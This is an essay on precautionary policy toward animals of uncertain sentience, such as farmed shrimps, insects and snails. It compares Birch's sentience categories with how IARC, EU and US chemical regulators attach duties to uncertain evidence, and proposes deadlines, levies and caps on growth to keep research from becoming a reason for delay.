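In *A Virtue of Precaution Regarding the Moral Status of Animals*, Knutsson and Munthe (2017) ask what sort of person one should be when an animal's sentience is uncertain, as well as what one should do. They accept that uncertainty can justify specific actions when these require little sacrifice. The entomologist Jeffrey Lockwood, for example, made his students anaesthetise insects before potentially painful experiments, which took only a few extra minutes. Similarly, someone buying a tie can choose a synthetic one instead of silk.

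Costly actions are harder to justify because of what Munthe calls the "price of precaution". Money and attention spent on one precaution are unavailable for others, and may be wasted if the animal feels nothing. Replacing a lawn with gravel might reduce insect suffering, but the owner could have spent the money helping animals that are clearly sentient. Knutsson and Munthe therefore think that uncertain sentience alone does not convincingly justify such expensive measures.

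Knutsson and Munthe argue instead that a decent person would notice these animals and take their possible interests into account. Such a person might still walk in the woods, but would be aware that this could harm insects. They present this view as a complement to duties about actions and admit that it gives less specific guidance.

This virtue is most useful where Birch's licensing scheme does not apply. Nobody has written a code for tarantula owners, but an owner can still handle the spider carefully and ask a vet about pain relief. The virtue is less useful to a ministry, which can inspect a farm's killing machine but not the farmer's character. Licensing, like other precautions, also costs money, so a government should check whether the money for a new code would do more good if it were spent on better conditions for farmed fish.

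### Living among insects

Most insects that people kill are not on farms. *Ethics for a large sentient world* (Birch, 2026) considers what people owe to the insects they kill with pesticides, flea treatments and malaria nets. One recent net treatment cramps mosquitoes' wing muscles, so they starve because they cannot fly. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them children under five.

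Birch wants to say that sentient beings have at least a right not to be harmed without adequate justification. But he thinks a stronger, "robust" right for every insect would rule out most pest control. Aphids are dangerous only in huge numbers, and a single one poses almost no threat to anyone's food, so nobody could kill it in self-defence.

Birch finds an alternative in essays Gandhi published in 1926. A mill owner had asked Gandhi about some 60 stray dogs, several of them rabid, and Gandhi said killing them all was permissible. He thought people should not harm living beings except to sustain themselves, to protect those in their care, or sometimes for the sake of the being they kill. For the first two purposes, they must do as little harm as possible, and only after careful thought and trying every way to avoid it. Birch adapts this to beings that are plausibly sentient. Under his version,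 a parent could hang an insecticide-treated net to prevent malaria, but nobody could farm animals for food that people do not need.

Pepper replies that robust rights can conflict. On her view, a farmer may sometimes be justified in killing insects to protect a food supply, but still wrongs them and so has a continuing duty to look for less harmful methods. Pepper also objects that if duties of care can cancel rights, a parent would be allowed to kill a million children to save one.

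Birch answers in *How to Live Nonviolently in a Large Sentient World* (2026) that Gandhi would require the parent to exhaust every peaceful option first, and that conflicts between people almost always have one. He still rejects robust rights for insects, because an individual does not really have such a right if others may kill it for a danger that only the whole group creates. This seems correct, since governments control many small risks by restricting people's freedom, for instance with speed limits, but not by killing people. But Birch concedes that Gandhi assumed too quickly that killing animals was unavoidable. Many Indian cities now catch, neuter and vaccinate stray dogs before returning them.

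In *Ethics for a tragic world*, O'Brien (2026) objects that duties of care do not extend far enough. An aid worker who distributes malaria nets has no personal duty of care to the thousands of strangers who will use them. Large indoor farms might one day grow crops without killing insects, but developing them would take big companies and governments, not villagers feeding their families. O'Brien suggests treating humanity as a single agent with a duty to care for all sentient beings. Birch agrees that personal duties of care do not realistically extend to everyone, and he does not fully endorse Gandhi's view.

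All of these views would let people keep using malaria nets for now, but Pepper's continuing duty would still be a useful addition to Birch's minimum. Birch already wants governments to revisit their decisions when new evidence appears. Pepper's view would also oblige those who benefit from a justified harm to look for ways to end it.

By one estimate, about 100 trillion insects are on insecticide-treated land in the United States at any one time. Adult insects are sentience candidates, but Birch reports very little evidence about which pesticides kill them more humanely, so a regulator cannot yet require the more humane product. It could require manufacturers to fund research on how long their products take to kill insects and what they do to them before death. Birch gives the same kind of duty to companies that farm animals classed as investigation priorities.

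## How cancer and chemical regulators attach duties to uncertain evidence

Pesticide makers already have to pay for research on whether their products harm people. Governments have spent decades deciding what duties chemical companies have to the public when the evidence of harm is incomplete. Some organizations only grade the evidence, while others also attach duties to the grades.

### Grading the evidence that something causes cancer

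The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, has evaluated possible causes of cancer since 1971. These "agents" include chemicals, viruses, drugs and occupations such as painting. A working group of independent scientists meets for about eight days and places each agent in one of four groups. ChemRadar's *Update the IARC Carcinogen List to the July 2026 Latest Version!* (2026) gives the number of agents in each group.

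| Group | Meaning | Agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | 135 |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | 98 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | 329 |
| 3 | Not classifiable | 498 |

Under the current rules, revised in IARC (2019), the scientists first grade three kinds of evidence separately. Evidence from people is "sufficient" if it convincingly shows that the agent causes cancer, and "limited" if chance, bias or another exposure could explain the link. Evidence from laboratory animals is usually sufficient if tumours increase in two species or in two independent studies of one species. Mechanistic evidence concerns whether the agent does what carcinogens typically do, such as damaging DNA or causing chronic inflammation.

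The working group then combines the three:

- **Group 1** requires sufficient evidence from people, or sufficient evidence from animals together with strong mechanistic evidence from exposed people.
- **Group 2A** usually requires two of the following: limited evidence from people, sufficient evidence from animals, and strong mechanistic evidence. At least one of the two must involve people or human cells.
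- **Group 2B** usually requires only one of them.
- **Group 3** takes almost everything else.

In June 2026, IARC placed butyl benzyl phthalate, which makes PVC flooring flexible, in Group 2B despite sufficient evidence from animals and strong mechanistic evidence (IARC 2026). The studies of people were inadequate, and in that case the rule requires strong mechanistic evidence from human cells or tissues for a higher classification.

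The rules also cover inferences from one chemical or species to another. A chemical can enter Group 2A without cancer studies of its own if strong mechanistic evidence places it in a class with a known or probable carcinogen. Scientists can discount tumours in rats if they have strong evidence that the mechanism causing them does not operate in people. Panels judging animal sentience make similar inferences from crabs to prawns, but they have no written rule about how closely related the species must be.

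IARC's standard for animal studies is stricter than the one-experiment rule that Birch proposed in 2017. IARC normally treats a result from a single experiment as limited evidence, with exceptions for unusually striking or well-conducted studies. By that standard, Crook's octopus experiment would probably count as limited evidence until another laboratory repeated it.

The groups grade the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. Very hot drinks and the insecticide DDT are both in Group 2A, but *Debunking the myths of the Monographs*, IARC's 2016 guide to common misunderstandings, explains that this does not make them equally dangerous. IARC also leaves regulation to governments, saying only that identifying a cancer hazard should lead to some action, which may be only an assessment of the risk. Birch attaches a similarly modest consequence to classifying a being as a sentience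 candidate.

### One promotion and one demotion

IARC lowered its classification of acrylonitrile, an ingredient of synthetic fibres and plastics, before later raising it. In 1987 the chemical was in Group 2A. IARC's *Acrylonitrile* describes 1,345 exposed men at an American textile plant who had developed eight lung cancers, where researchers expected 4.4. But from 1976 to 1981, the researchers found only two new cases among the men, against an expected 2.8. In 1998 a working group judged the evidence from people inadequate and moved acrylonitrile to Group 2B, according to the chemical safety database INCHEM.

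In June 2024 another working group moved acrylonitrile to Group 1. Stayner, Carreón-Valencia and colleagues (2024), in *Carcinogenicity of talc and acrylonitrile*, cite a study of 25,460 workers at eight facilities, in which deaths from lung cancer rose with exposure. IARC (2024) explains that the chemical had become a high priority for review partly because newer studies could take smoking into account.

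Coffee moved the other way, from Group 2B to Group 3. IARC put it in Group 2B in 1991 because some studies linked it to bladder cancer, but many of them had not adequately accounted for smoking, which causes bladder cancer and often goes with coffee drinking. The working group moved it to Group 3 in 2016, when there were nearly 500 relevant studies of people and most of the good ones showed no consistent link, according to IARC's *Q&A on Monographs Volume 116* (2018).

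The working group concluded that coffee was unlikely to cause a few cancers, including those of the breast and prostate, but it could not reach a conclusion for more than 20 others. It did not re-evaluate tea. One news report misstated these findings in its headline, *Coffee, tea and maté found non-carcinogenic, unless served over 70°C* (ecancer, 2016).

Group 3 is easy to misread because it mixes agents that scientists have studied thoroughly with agents they have hardly studied. Until 2019, IARC also had a Group 4 for agents that were probably not carcinogenic, but it only ever contained one chemical. A working group can now add a sentence saying that an agent is well studied and shows no evidence of carcinogenic activity. Birch's "neither" category needs a similar sentence. It contains the bodies of brain-dead patients, and it could also contain mussels, which hardly anyone has studied.

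### A priority list for reviews, not for research

About every five years, IARC asks a separate advisory group which agents it should evaluate next. In March 2024, 28 scientists considered more than 200 agents for 2025 to 2029. An agent's priority depended on whether people are currently exposed to it and whether there is enough evidence to support a new or changed classification (Berrington de González, Masten and colleagues, 2024, *Advisory Group recommendations on priorities for the IARC Monographs*).

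IARC's exposure condition resembles Birch's requirement that human activity affect an investigation priority, but the two differ on evidence. Microplastics received no priority from IARC, although people everywhere are exposed to them, because the existing evidence did not appear to support a first classification. Birch would treat such a gap in the evidence as a reason for urgent research. IARC does not recommend research, so its list makes no one responsible for filling the gap.

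A high priority doesn't mean an agent is likely to be dangerous either. Butyl benzyl phthalate and two related chemicals were high priorities, and all three ended up in Group 2B.

Governments that adopt Birch's categories would need one list of animals to review and another of animals to research. House crickets may be ready for a new review because recent experiments have added to the evidence about them, while whiteleg shrimps need experiments first. With a single list, governments would either ask panels to review animals without new evidence or fund research on animals that already have enough evidence for a decision.

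### Duties under European law

European Union law has its own categories for carcinogens. Category 1A covers known human carcinogens, based mostly on evidence from people. Category 1B covers presumed human carcinogens, based mostly on evidence from animals, and category 2 covers suspected ones, based on less convincing evidence. Companies classify many substances themselves, but once the EU adopts a harmonised classification for a substance, everyone who classifies it must use that classification (Norwegian Environment Agency, *Høring*, 2026).

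Categories 1A and 1B bring much the same duties. Companies generally may not sell these substances to the public above set concentrations, and employers must replace them where technically possible. Category 2 mainly brings warnings and safety information. The EU put acrylonitrile in category 1B without waiting for a conclusive study of workers' deaths, so European employers already had strict duties during years when IARC called it only "possibly" carcinogenic.

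The EU has also extended this approach to other harms. Stapelfeld (2026), in *CLP*, describes four new hazard classes for chemicals that disrupt hormones or persist in the environment. Companies have had to apply them to new substances since May 2025 and to new mixtures since May 2026. Substances already on sale had until November 2026. Regulators can therefore give an existing industry more time than a new one and still set a fixed deadline.

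REACH, the EU's main chemicals regulation, adds a Candidate List of "substances of very high concern". Carcinogens in categories 1A and 1B are eligible, but those in category 2 are not eligible on that ground alone. The list had 253 entries in February 2026, according to recyclingportal.eu's *ECHA adds two hazardous chemicals to the Candidate List*. Listing triggers several duties:

- Suppliers of the substance must update the safety data sheets they give customers, as AIHA's *Two New Substances Added to European Chemicals Agency's Hazardous Chemicals List* (2026) notes.
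- Suppliers of a product that contains more than 0.1% of the substance must tell business customers, and any consumer who asks.
- Producers and importers must also notify the European Chemicals Agency if the amount in such products exceeds one tonne a year, according to the testing company Bureau Veritas.

The substances are candidates for a second list, the Authorisation List. Companies can't use a substance on that list unless they apply for authorisation, as Turkchem's *ECHA Lists Two More Substances as SVHC* (2026) explains. Listing a substance as a candidate is the closest parallel to classifying a being as a sentience candidate, because it brings modest duties at once and leaves the decision about heavier ones for later.

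A listed substance may never become subject to the heavier duties. CHEM Trust's *How long will substances of very high concern still be allowed* (2026) reports that plastics in contact with food may still legally contain 23 of the listed substances. The European Food Safety Authority thought only one of those permissions, for melamine, needed a review. CHEM Trust, which campaigns against harmful chemicals, objects to this. But a use may be safe if very little of the substance reaches the food, so permitting it does not necessarily mean the list has failed. Similarly, farming a sentience candidate could remain legal after a panel had considered the precautions.

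REACH also places duties on companies before anyone has found a hazard. Under its "no data, no market" rule, a company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and supply safety data, with some exemptions. The data requirements increase at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Companies that register the same substance share data and costs, and they may test on vertebrates only as a last resort. But the agency examines only some registrations in detail, so a company can sell a substance for years on poor data.

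### Deadlines in American law

The United States rewrote its Toxic Substances Control Act in 2016 to speed up the review of chemicals already on sale. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must take nine to twelve months to decide whether a chemical is a high or low priority. A chemical is a high priority if it may present an unreasonable risk because of a potential hazard and a potential route of exposure.

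The EPA may call a chemical a low priority only if it has enough information to show that the chemical does not meet the standard for high priority. If the information is still insufficient after an extension, the chemical becomes a high priority. Missing information therefore leads to more scrutiny of a chemical, whereas under Birch's definitions a lack of welfare research can keep an animal from being classed as a sentience candidate.

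The EPA must complete a full risk evaluation of a high-priority chemical within three years, or three and a half with an extension. If it finds an unreasonable risk, it must propose rules within one year and finish them within two, though it can extend these deadlines too.

The EPA has missed most of its deadlines for evaluating chemicals. It finished one of the first ten evaluations on time. In December 2019 it named twenty more chemicals as high priorities, which made their evaluations due by June 2023 at the latest, but the first did not appear until September 2024. Campaigners sued, and a settlement set new deadlines. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to return to judging each use of a chemical separately, instead of making one finding for the chemical as a whole.

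### Matching the tiers to Birch's categories

No tier corresponds exactly to one of Birch's categories, but some are close.

| Birch's category | IARC | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience candidate | Groups 1, 2A and 2B | Carcinogen categories 1A, 1B and 2; the Candidate List | High-priority chemicals with good evidence of a hazard |
| Investigation priority | Agents in Group 3, or not yet evaluated, that people are exposed to and that research could move up | Substances for which authorities have ordered more tests | High-priority chemicals with too little information |
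| Neither | Well-studied agents with no evidence of carcinogenic activity, and agents nobody has reason to evaluate | Substances that tests give no reason to classify | Low-priority chemicals |

Groups 2A and 2B belong in the top row because a possibility can be realistic without being likely. Birch's top category therefore covers a range of evidence that IARC divides into three groups. An octopus and a little-studied beetle could both be candidates, although the case for the octopus is much stronger. A panel could keep the single category and publish a grade beside each animal's name, which would help people match precautions to the evidence.

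The analogy between chemicals and sentience candidates is weaker for Birch's second condition, that people know enough to design precautions. They usually know enough about a chemical, because less exposure generally means less risk. An employer can install better ventilation without understanding how a vapour causes cancer. A farmer of fly larvae has no equally general precaution except keeping fewer larvae.

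### What sentience panels could borrow

Published criteria would be the easiest practice for sentience panels to adopt. IARC's rules specify in advance what counts as sufficient evidence, how to combine different kinds of evidence and when to discount a result. Sentience panels could do the same with the eight criteria from the 2021 review, and could state how many independent experiments they require. IARC can also invite a few experts with conflicts of interest to contribute their knowledge, but they do not take part in the evaluation. A panel on fly larvae could hear from an industry scientist on the same terms.

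Regulators could also require data from businesses that use sentience candidates, and Birch's licensing proposal already resembles REACH's "no data, no market" rule. Licensing could also follow REACH by requiring more data from larger operations. A small snail farm might only have to review existing research, while a company rearing billions of larvae would have to pay for experiments. REACH's cost-sharing rule is also a model for making later applicants reimburse the first for a share of its research costs.

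Fixed review dates also help, provided the responsible body has enough staff to meet them and can be taken to court if it misses them. The American record suggests that a date alone is not enough.

### What chemicals have that animals lack

Researchers can eventually check a suspicion about a chemical against what happens to people. Death records helped to settle the case of acrylonitrile, and IARC reports that studies of exposed people provided key evidence for most of the 24 agents added to Group 1 since its 2008–2009 re-evaluation. Toxicologists can also use chemicals known to cause cancer in people to judge their tests, by checking how many of them also cause tumours in rats.

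Nobody can check a test of shrimp sentience in this way, because nobody has an independent list of which species are sentient. The pass rates in the earlier example of an imperfect test were invented, and no survey of species could supply real ones. More experiments can still raise or lower confidence, but they can't provide the equivalent of a death record, so a government that waited for one before imposing any duties would never impose them.

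People exposed to chemicals can also report symptoms, join a union or sue. Stayner and colleagues list four observers at the 2024 meeting on talc and acrylonitrile, two of whom had worked as experts in talc lawsuits. The prospect of lawsuits gives companies a reason to investigate their products even when regulators are slow. Shrimps can't sue, and the way a shrimp died doesn't harm the customer who eats it. A shrimp farm therefore has less reason to look for problems, and any duty to the shrimps depends on inspectors or welfare groups who can get onto the farm and see how it treats them.

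## Preventing research from becoming a reason for delay

A government that classes shrimps as an investigation priority accepts that people should study them, but Birch's framework sets no deadline for that research. Meanwhile, farms can breed and kill more shrimps every year.

Birch thinks people who disagree about precautions for sentience candidates, such as crabs, should still settle on a policy "rather than leaving the matter unresolved indefinitely", and should revisit it periodically. For investigation priorities, he asks only that people improve the evidence "as a matter of urgency". He doesn't specify how long that may take, or what should happen if nobody does it. His 2017 rule was stricter because it required an early review.

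The gap is awkward for Birch because he endorses what the philosopher Daniel Steel calls the meta-precautionary principle, that scientific uncertainty should never paralyse policy-making. Steel argues that the precautionary principle is a family of principles for different policy problems, all of which share this norm. Birch includes the norm in the duties for candidates. But people are more uncertain about shrimps than about crabs, so uncertainty is more likely to paralyse policy on shrimps, and the norm ought to cover them too.

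Steel's principle allows a ministry to wait two years for a particular study's result, provided it decides now what it will do if the result never arrives. A ministry is paralysed if it waits for "more research" with no study in mind.

Birch could answer that his licensing scheme would protect farmed animals classed as investigation priorities in the meantime. The scheme would help wherever a government adopted it, but a provisional code could stay in force for decades without anyone deciding whether the animals are sentience candidates.

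### Growing farms and a small research budget

Romero Waldhorn and Autric estimated in *Shrimp production* that farms kill about 440 billion shrimps a year. Rethink Priorities used that figure to forecast shrimp farming in 2033, and made a similar forecast for black soldier fly larvae and mealworms. The ranges in the table are Rethink Priorities' 90% credible intervals.

| Animals | Killed in a year | Forecast for 2033 | State of the research |
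|---|---|---|---|
| Farmed shrimps | 440 billion (300–620 billion) | 763 billion (520 billion–1.1 trillion) | One peer-reviewed experimental article devoted entirely to whiteleg shrimps |
| Black soldier fly larvae and mealworms | 472 billion (51 billion–2.6 trillion) | 4.9 trillion (1.8–17.3 trillion) | For soldier flies, work on slaughter, brain cells and responses to heat |
| Farmed snails | Not in the forecast | Not in the forecast | One report of trace conditioning, from 1982 |

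The shrimp forecast is more reliable than the snail forecast. Farmed production of all aquatic animals passed 100 million tonnes for the first time in 2024, according to The Fish Site, and the UN's FAO expected it to grow by 2.7% in 2025. Birch reports growing interest in snail farming but gives no count.

The insect forecast is much less certain. Rethink Priorities took it from unpublished estimates made in 2024, before a French court ordered the mealworm company Ÿnsect to close in December 2025 (AgTechNavigator, *Ÿnsect's collapse raises big questions*, 2025). Ÿnsect had raised over $600 million, nearly a third of all the money in the industry. Vox's *Bugs were supposed to be the future of food* (2026) reports that almost a quarter of the 20 or so largest insect start-ups had failed by March 2026. Tyson Foods and the Dutch company Protix also put a factory in Nebraska on hold. Vox estimates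 the factory would have killed about 300 billion larvae a year, more than half of the current world total in the table.

Other companies are still building factories. Volare opened a €15 million factory in Finland in October 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Volare opens €15M 10,000 m² insect protein factory, secures €7.1M to scale* (2026). AgFunderNews' *Insect ag recalibrates after a brutal shakeout* describes a plant in Vietnam that makes 300 to 400 tonnes of insect meal a month, another under construction in Tunisia, and plans by Protix to move production to Southeast Asia. If most companies fail to make a profit, Rethink Priorities expects numbers near the bottom of its range, which is still 1.8 trillion insects a year.

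Research money is tiny by comparison. In one of the larger grants, *Queen Mary University of London Animal Sentience Research*, Open Philanthropy gave £760,184 (about $981,000) over three years to support work by Lars Chittka and Birch. The same funder, now called Coefficient Giving, gave £107,397 for the University of Stirling's *Critical Advances in Insect Welfare Research and Academic Field-Building*. A third grant, Wild Animal Initiative's *Developing, testing and validating indicators of wild insect welfare*, is for $92,148 and covers crickets, cockroaches and carrion beetles.

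These three grants total roughly $1.2 million, whereas investors and governments put about $2 billion into insect farming start-ups. There are other grants, but even ten times as much research money would be less than 1% of that investment.

### Why the research does not get done

A company that farms an animal classed as an investigation priority has little to gain from studying whether it can suffer. If the study finds no signs of suffering, the company carries on as before, and if it does find them, the company may have to change its methods. Birch's "pockets of ignorance" can form in this way.

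Some producers also demand proof of suffering, as people in the shellfish industry did when they defended eyestalk removal to Birch. He calls this a bias towards the status quo. Critics must supply proof, but breeders don't have to, even though they have no proof that the practice is painless. Since no experiment can prove that a shrimp suffers, breeders can repeat the demand after every new study. Customers may not notice that safeguards are missing. Birch found a British shrimp farm advertising "high welfare standards" on its website, but he could not tell where those standards were published or who oversaw them.

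Public bodies rarely fund this research, because none of them is responsible for commissioning it. The British government paid for the 2021 review of octopuses and crabs because it needed advice on a bill it was drafting, as Birch recalls in CORDIS's *A framework for animal sentience*. It no longer had that reason once Parliament had passed the bill. Ordinary science funders will not pay for insect welfare research, according to *Help fund insect welfare science*, the post that launched the Arthropoda Foundation. The foundation's organisers thought they could easily give out about $100,000 a year at first. That would support two or three small projects, since a study or a master's student in the United States often costs about $35,000 a year or less.

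Investment makes delay harder to reverse, because a new rule costs more once farms have been built and must refit. Public investment also creates a conflict of interest, since a ministry that has financed a farm, or promised to buy from it, has a reason not to look for evidence that its animals suffer. The French government supplied a quarter of Ÿnsect's funding, and the US Department of Agriculture awarded $11.7 million to another French company, Innovafeed, for a fertiliser project in Illinois. The industry's European trade group now wants the EU to require school cafeterias and other public food services to buy insect products.

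After the recent failures, a company close to bankruptcy can plausibly say that it has no money for research. But if a government sets rules during a slump, fewer new factories will need refitting. Browning and Veit argue that now may be a key time to protect farmed insects, because companies are still developing their guidelines.

Public pressure has sometimes helped break a stalemate of this kind. In *Overconfidence about sentience is everywhere* (Oxford University Press), Birch writes that until the 1980s surgeons routinely operated on newborn babies without anaesthetic, because they worried about the drugs and doubted that newborns felt pain. Researchers then found that the operations caused massive stress responses and lasting harm, and a public outcry helped change the practice. In a comment below the essay, a surgeon who qualified in 1966 disputes this, saying that only circumcisions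 were done without anaesthetic. However common the practice was, shrimps depend on campaigners to complain on their behalf, while newborns had parents who could do so.

### Ways to force a decision

The simplest remedy is a review date, which takes almost no effort to set and obliges someone to look at the evidence again. But a reviewer can conclude every few years that more research is needed, and an agency can easily miss its deadlines, as American chemical regulators have. The review should therefore end in a decision. The responsible body could promote the animal, remove it from the list, or renew its status once. To renew, it would have to name the study it was waiting for and who was funding it.

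Fixed review intervals suit slow-growing industries better than fast-growing ones. Rethink Priorities' midpoint forecast is that the number of farmed insects will rise about tenfold between 2023 and 2033, doubling roughly every three years. Shrimp farming would grow much more slowly. Since the insect forecast may be badly wrong, a government could schedule a review every five years or whenever output doubles, whichever comes first.

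Promotion by default would go further. If the industry had funded no adequate research by the deadline, its animals would automatically become sentience candidates. A lack of data would then count against producers, as it does under the American rule that treats a chemical with too little data as a high priority. But an industry's failure to fund research is not evidence about the animal. If a mealworm company went bankrupt, its mealworms would be promoted even though nobody had learned more about what mealworms feel or need.

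Promoting an investigation priority to sentience candidate does not guarantee action either. Birch counts all adult fishes as candidates, yet many farmed fish species have no code of good practice. It would be better to keep the classification and change the duties once the deadline passes. The farm would then have to meet the slaughter rules for candidates, and the government would have to decide whether to take further precautions, while the published classification would still reflect the evidence accurately.

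A levy on producers would address the shortage of research money. Farms produced 7.4 million tonnes of shrimps and prawns in 2020, according to Fishcount's *Wild caught shrimp numbers*. A levy of ten US cents a tonne would raise $740,000 a year, enough to test about seven of the eight criteria in one species if each test cost $100,000. The same rate would raise only $500 a year from a factory making 5,000 tonnes of insect meal, the planned capacity of Volare's plant. That factory would have to pay $20 a tonne to fund one test a year alone, so insect producers would need to pool their contributions or get public help. No authority can tax shrimp farms worldwide, but a large importer could charge the levy at its border. An independent body should decide how the money is spent, because the industry could otherwise choose studies that pose no risk to its business and resolve nothing.

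A cap on growth limits how many animals are at risk while researchers work. It also keeps companies from spending money on buildings they may later have to alter. The cap should count animals, because a farm could stay under a tonnage cap while raising more larvae by killing them younger. In Europe, high costs are already restraining the industry, so a cap would cost companies little now and would matter mainly if growth resumed.

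A cap shields existing companies from competition and may push production abroad. Protix is already heading for Southeast Asia because labour, buildings and energy are cheaper there and feed rules are looser. Welfare conditions on imports could limit the damage. According to the French producer Agronutris, insect products entering the EU must already meet EU feed standards, so a welfare condition would not be a new kind of rule.

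The most drastic option is a moratorium. Birch prefers licensing new kinds of farming to banning them, except for octopus farming. He is more open to time-limited bans on brain organoid research if scientists create organoids that are sentience candidates. A moratorium on farming a species that nobody farms yet would put no one out of work, and it would give would-be farmers a strong reason to pay for studies. It should allow a small pilot farm, because researchers need to observe animals on a farm to learn what harms them there. A moratorium on shrimp farming would close a huge established industry based on little evidence.

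The best arrangement for shrimps is probably a levy with a fixed decision date. For fly larvae, it is probably a decision tied to output, with stricter duties if the date passes and the industry has funded no research. Governments should reserve moratoriums for species that are not farmed.

### The case for patience

A serious argument against deadlines is that if governments promoted animals to "sentience candidate" without evidence, the term would mean little more than that someone was worried about them. A fishing company could then dismiss the label for crabs, where the evidence is good, by pointing to animals that got it because a deadline had expired. Governments can avoid most of this problem by requiring evidence for the label and making only the duties apply by default when a deadline expires.

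Well-meant precautions can also do harm if people choose them without evidence, and even a modest study can correct the mistake. For example, many people believed that adult black soldier flies cannot eat, and a code based on that belief would have let farms leave their breeding flies unfed. *Contrary to popular belief, adult black soldier flies can eat* summarises research, funded by Rethink Priorities, which found that the adults have working mouthparts and can take liquid and semi-liquid food.

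It is harder to show that the label itself has attracted research. *Flexible Self-Protection as Evidence of Pain-Like States in House Crickets* reports a careful, fully blinded experiment in which neither the cricket's sex nor a more stressful environment changed the result. Birch already counts adult crickets as candidates, so the experiment shows that research can continue after promotion to that status.

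The black soldier fly is a better test, because its larvae are an investigation priority. The Barrett Lab's *Breaking new ground in insect neurobiology & welfare* says that producers previously had no empirical evidence on how to kill the larvae humanely, and that the lab's grinding procedure kills a high percentage of them instantly. *Research summary brain cell counts in black soldier flies* describes counting brain cells in adults and in larvae at the first, fourth and sixth stages. *Standardized Protocols for Global and Local Thermal Nociception in Black Soldier Fly*, a preprint from May 2026, sets out standard ways to test how the larvae respond to damaging heat.

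This progress is real but uneven. The grinding study helps with the second condition for candidature, knowing enough to design precautions. The other two studies add little to the case for the first condition, a realistic possibility of sentience, because the number of brain cells is a poor guide to sentience and detecting heat is not the same as feeling pain. None of the three studies tests whether a larva will tolerate more heat to get better food.

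The grinding study also weakens the argument for waiting. It produced a usable precaution without settling whether the larvae are sentient, so a regulator could require the procedure now while sentience research continues. Rethink Priorities' *Strategies for helping farmed shrimp* takes the same view of shrimp and urges funders to act soon on existing evidence.

### Telling active investigation from parking

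An animal is parked if it stays on the list while nobody is working to get it off. An outsider can usually find out by checking a few things:

- **Who has to decide, and when.** If no official can name the person or the date, nobody is likely to decide.
- **What result would change the classification.** Researchers who are serious about an answer can describe it before they start. If critics ask for a new kind of evidence after each positive study, they are probably not waiting for evidence.
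- **Whether the studies address the missing condition.** Ten papers on what shrimps eat will not show whether they suffer.
- **Whether research keeps pace with farming.** A budget that stays flat while output doubles is a bad sign.
- **What farms must do meanwhile.** If they have adopted no precautions at all, even cheap ones with little risk of harm, then "more research" is serving as permission.
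- **What happened after the last result.** Somerville's team found that warmer ice slurry takes far longer to suppress a shrimp's brain activity. A regulator who is paying attention should by now have asked farms what temperature they use.

Black soldier fly larvae pass some of these checks, because several teams are studying them and farms have a tested killing method. They fail the first check, because no official has a deadline for classifying them. Snails do worse, since the flawed 1982 experiment on pond snails is still the only report of trace conditioning in snails that Birch cites.
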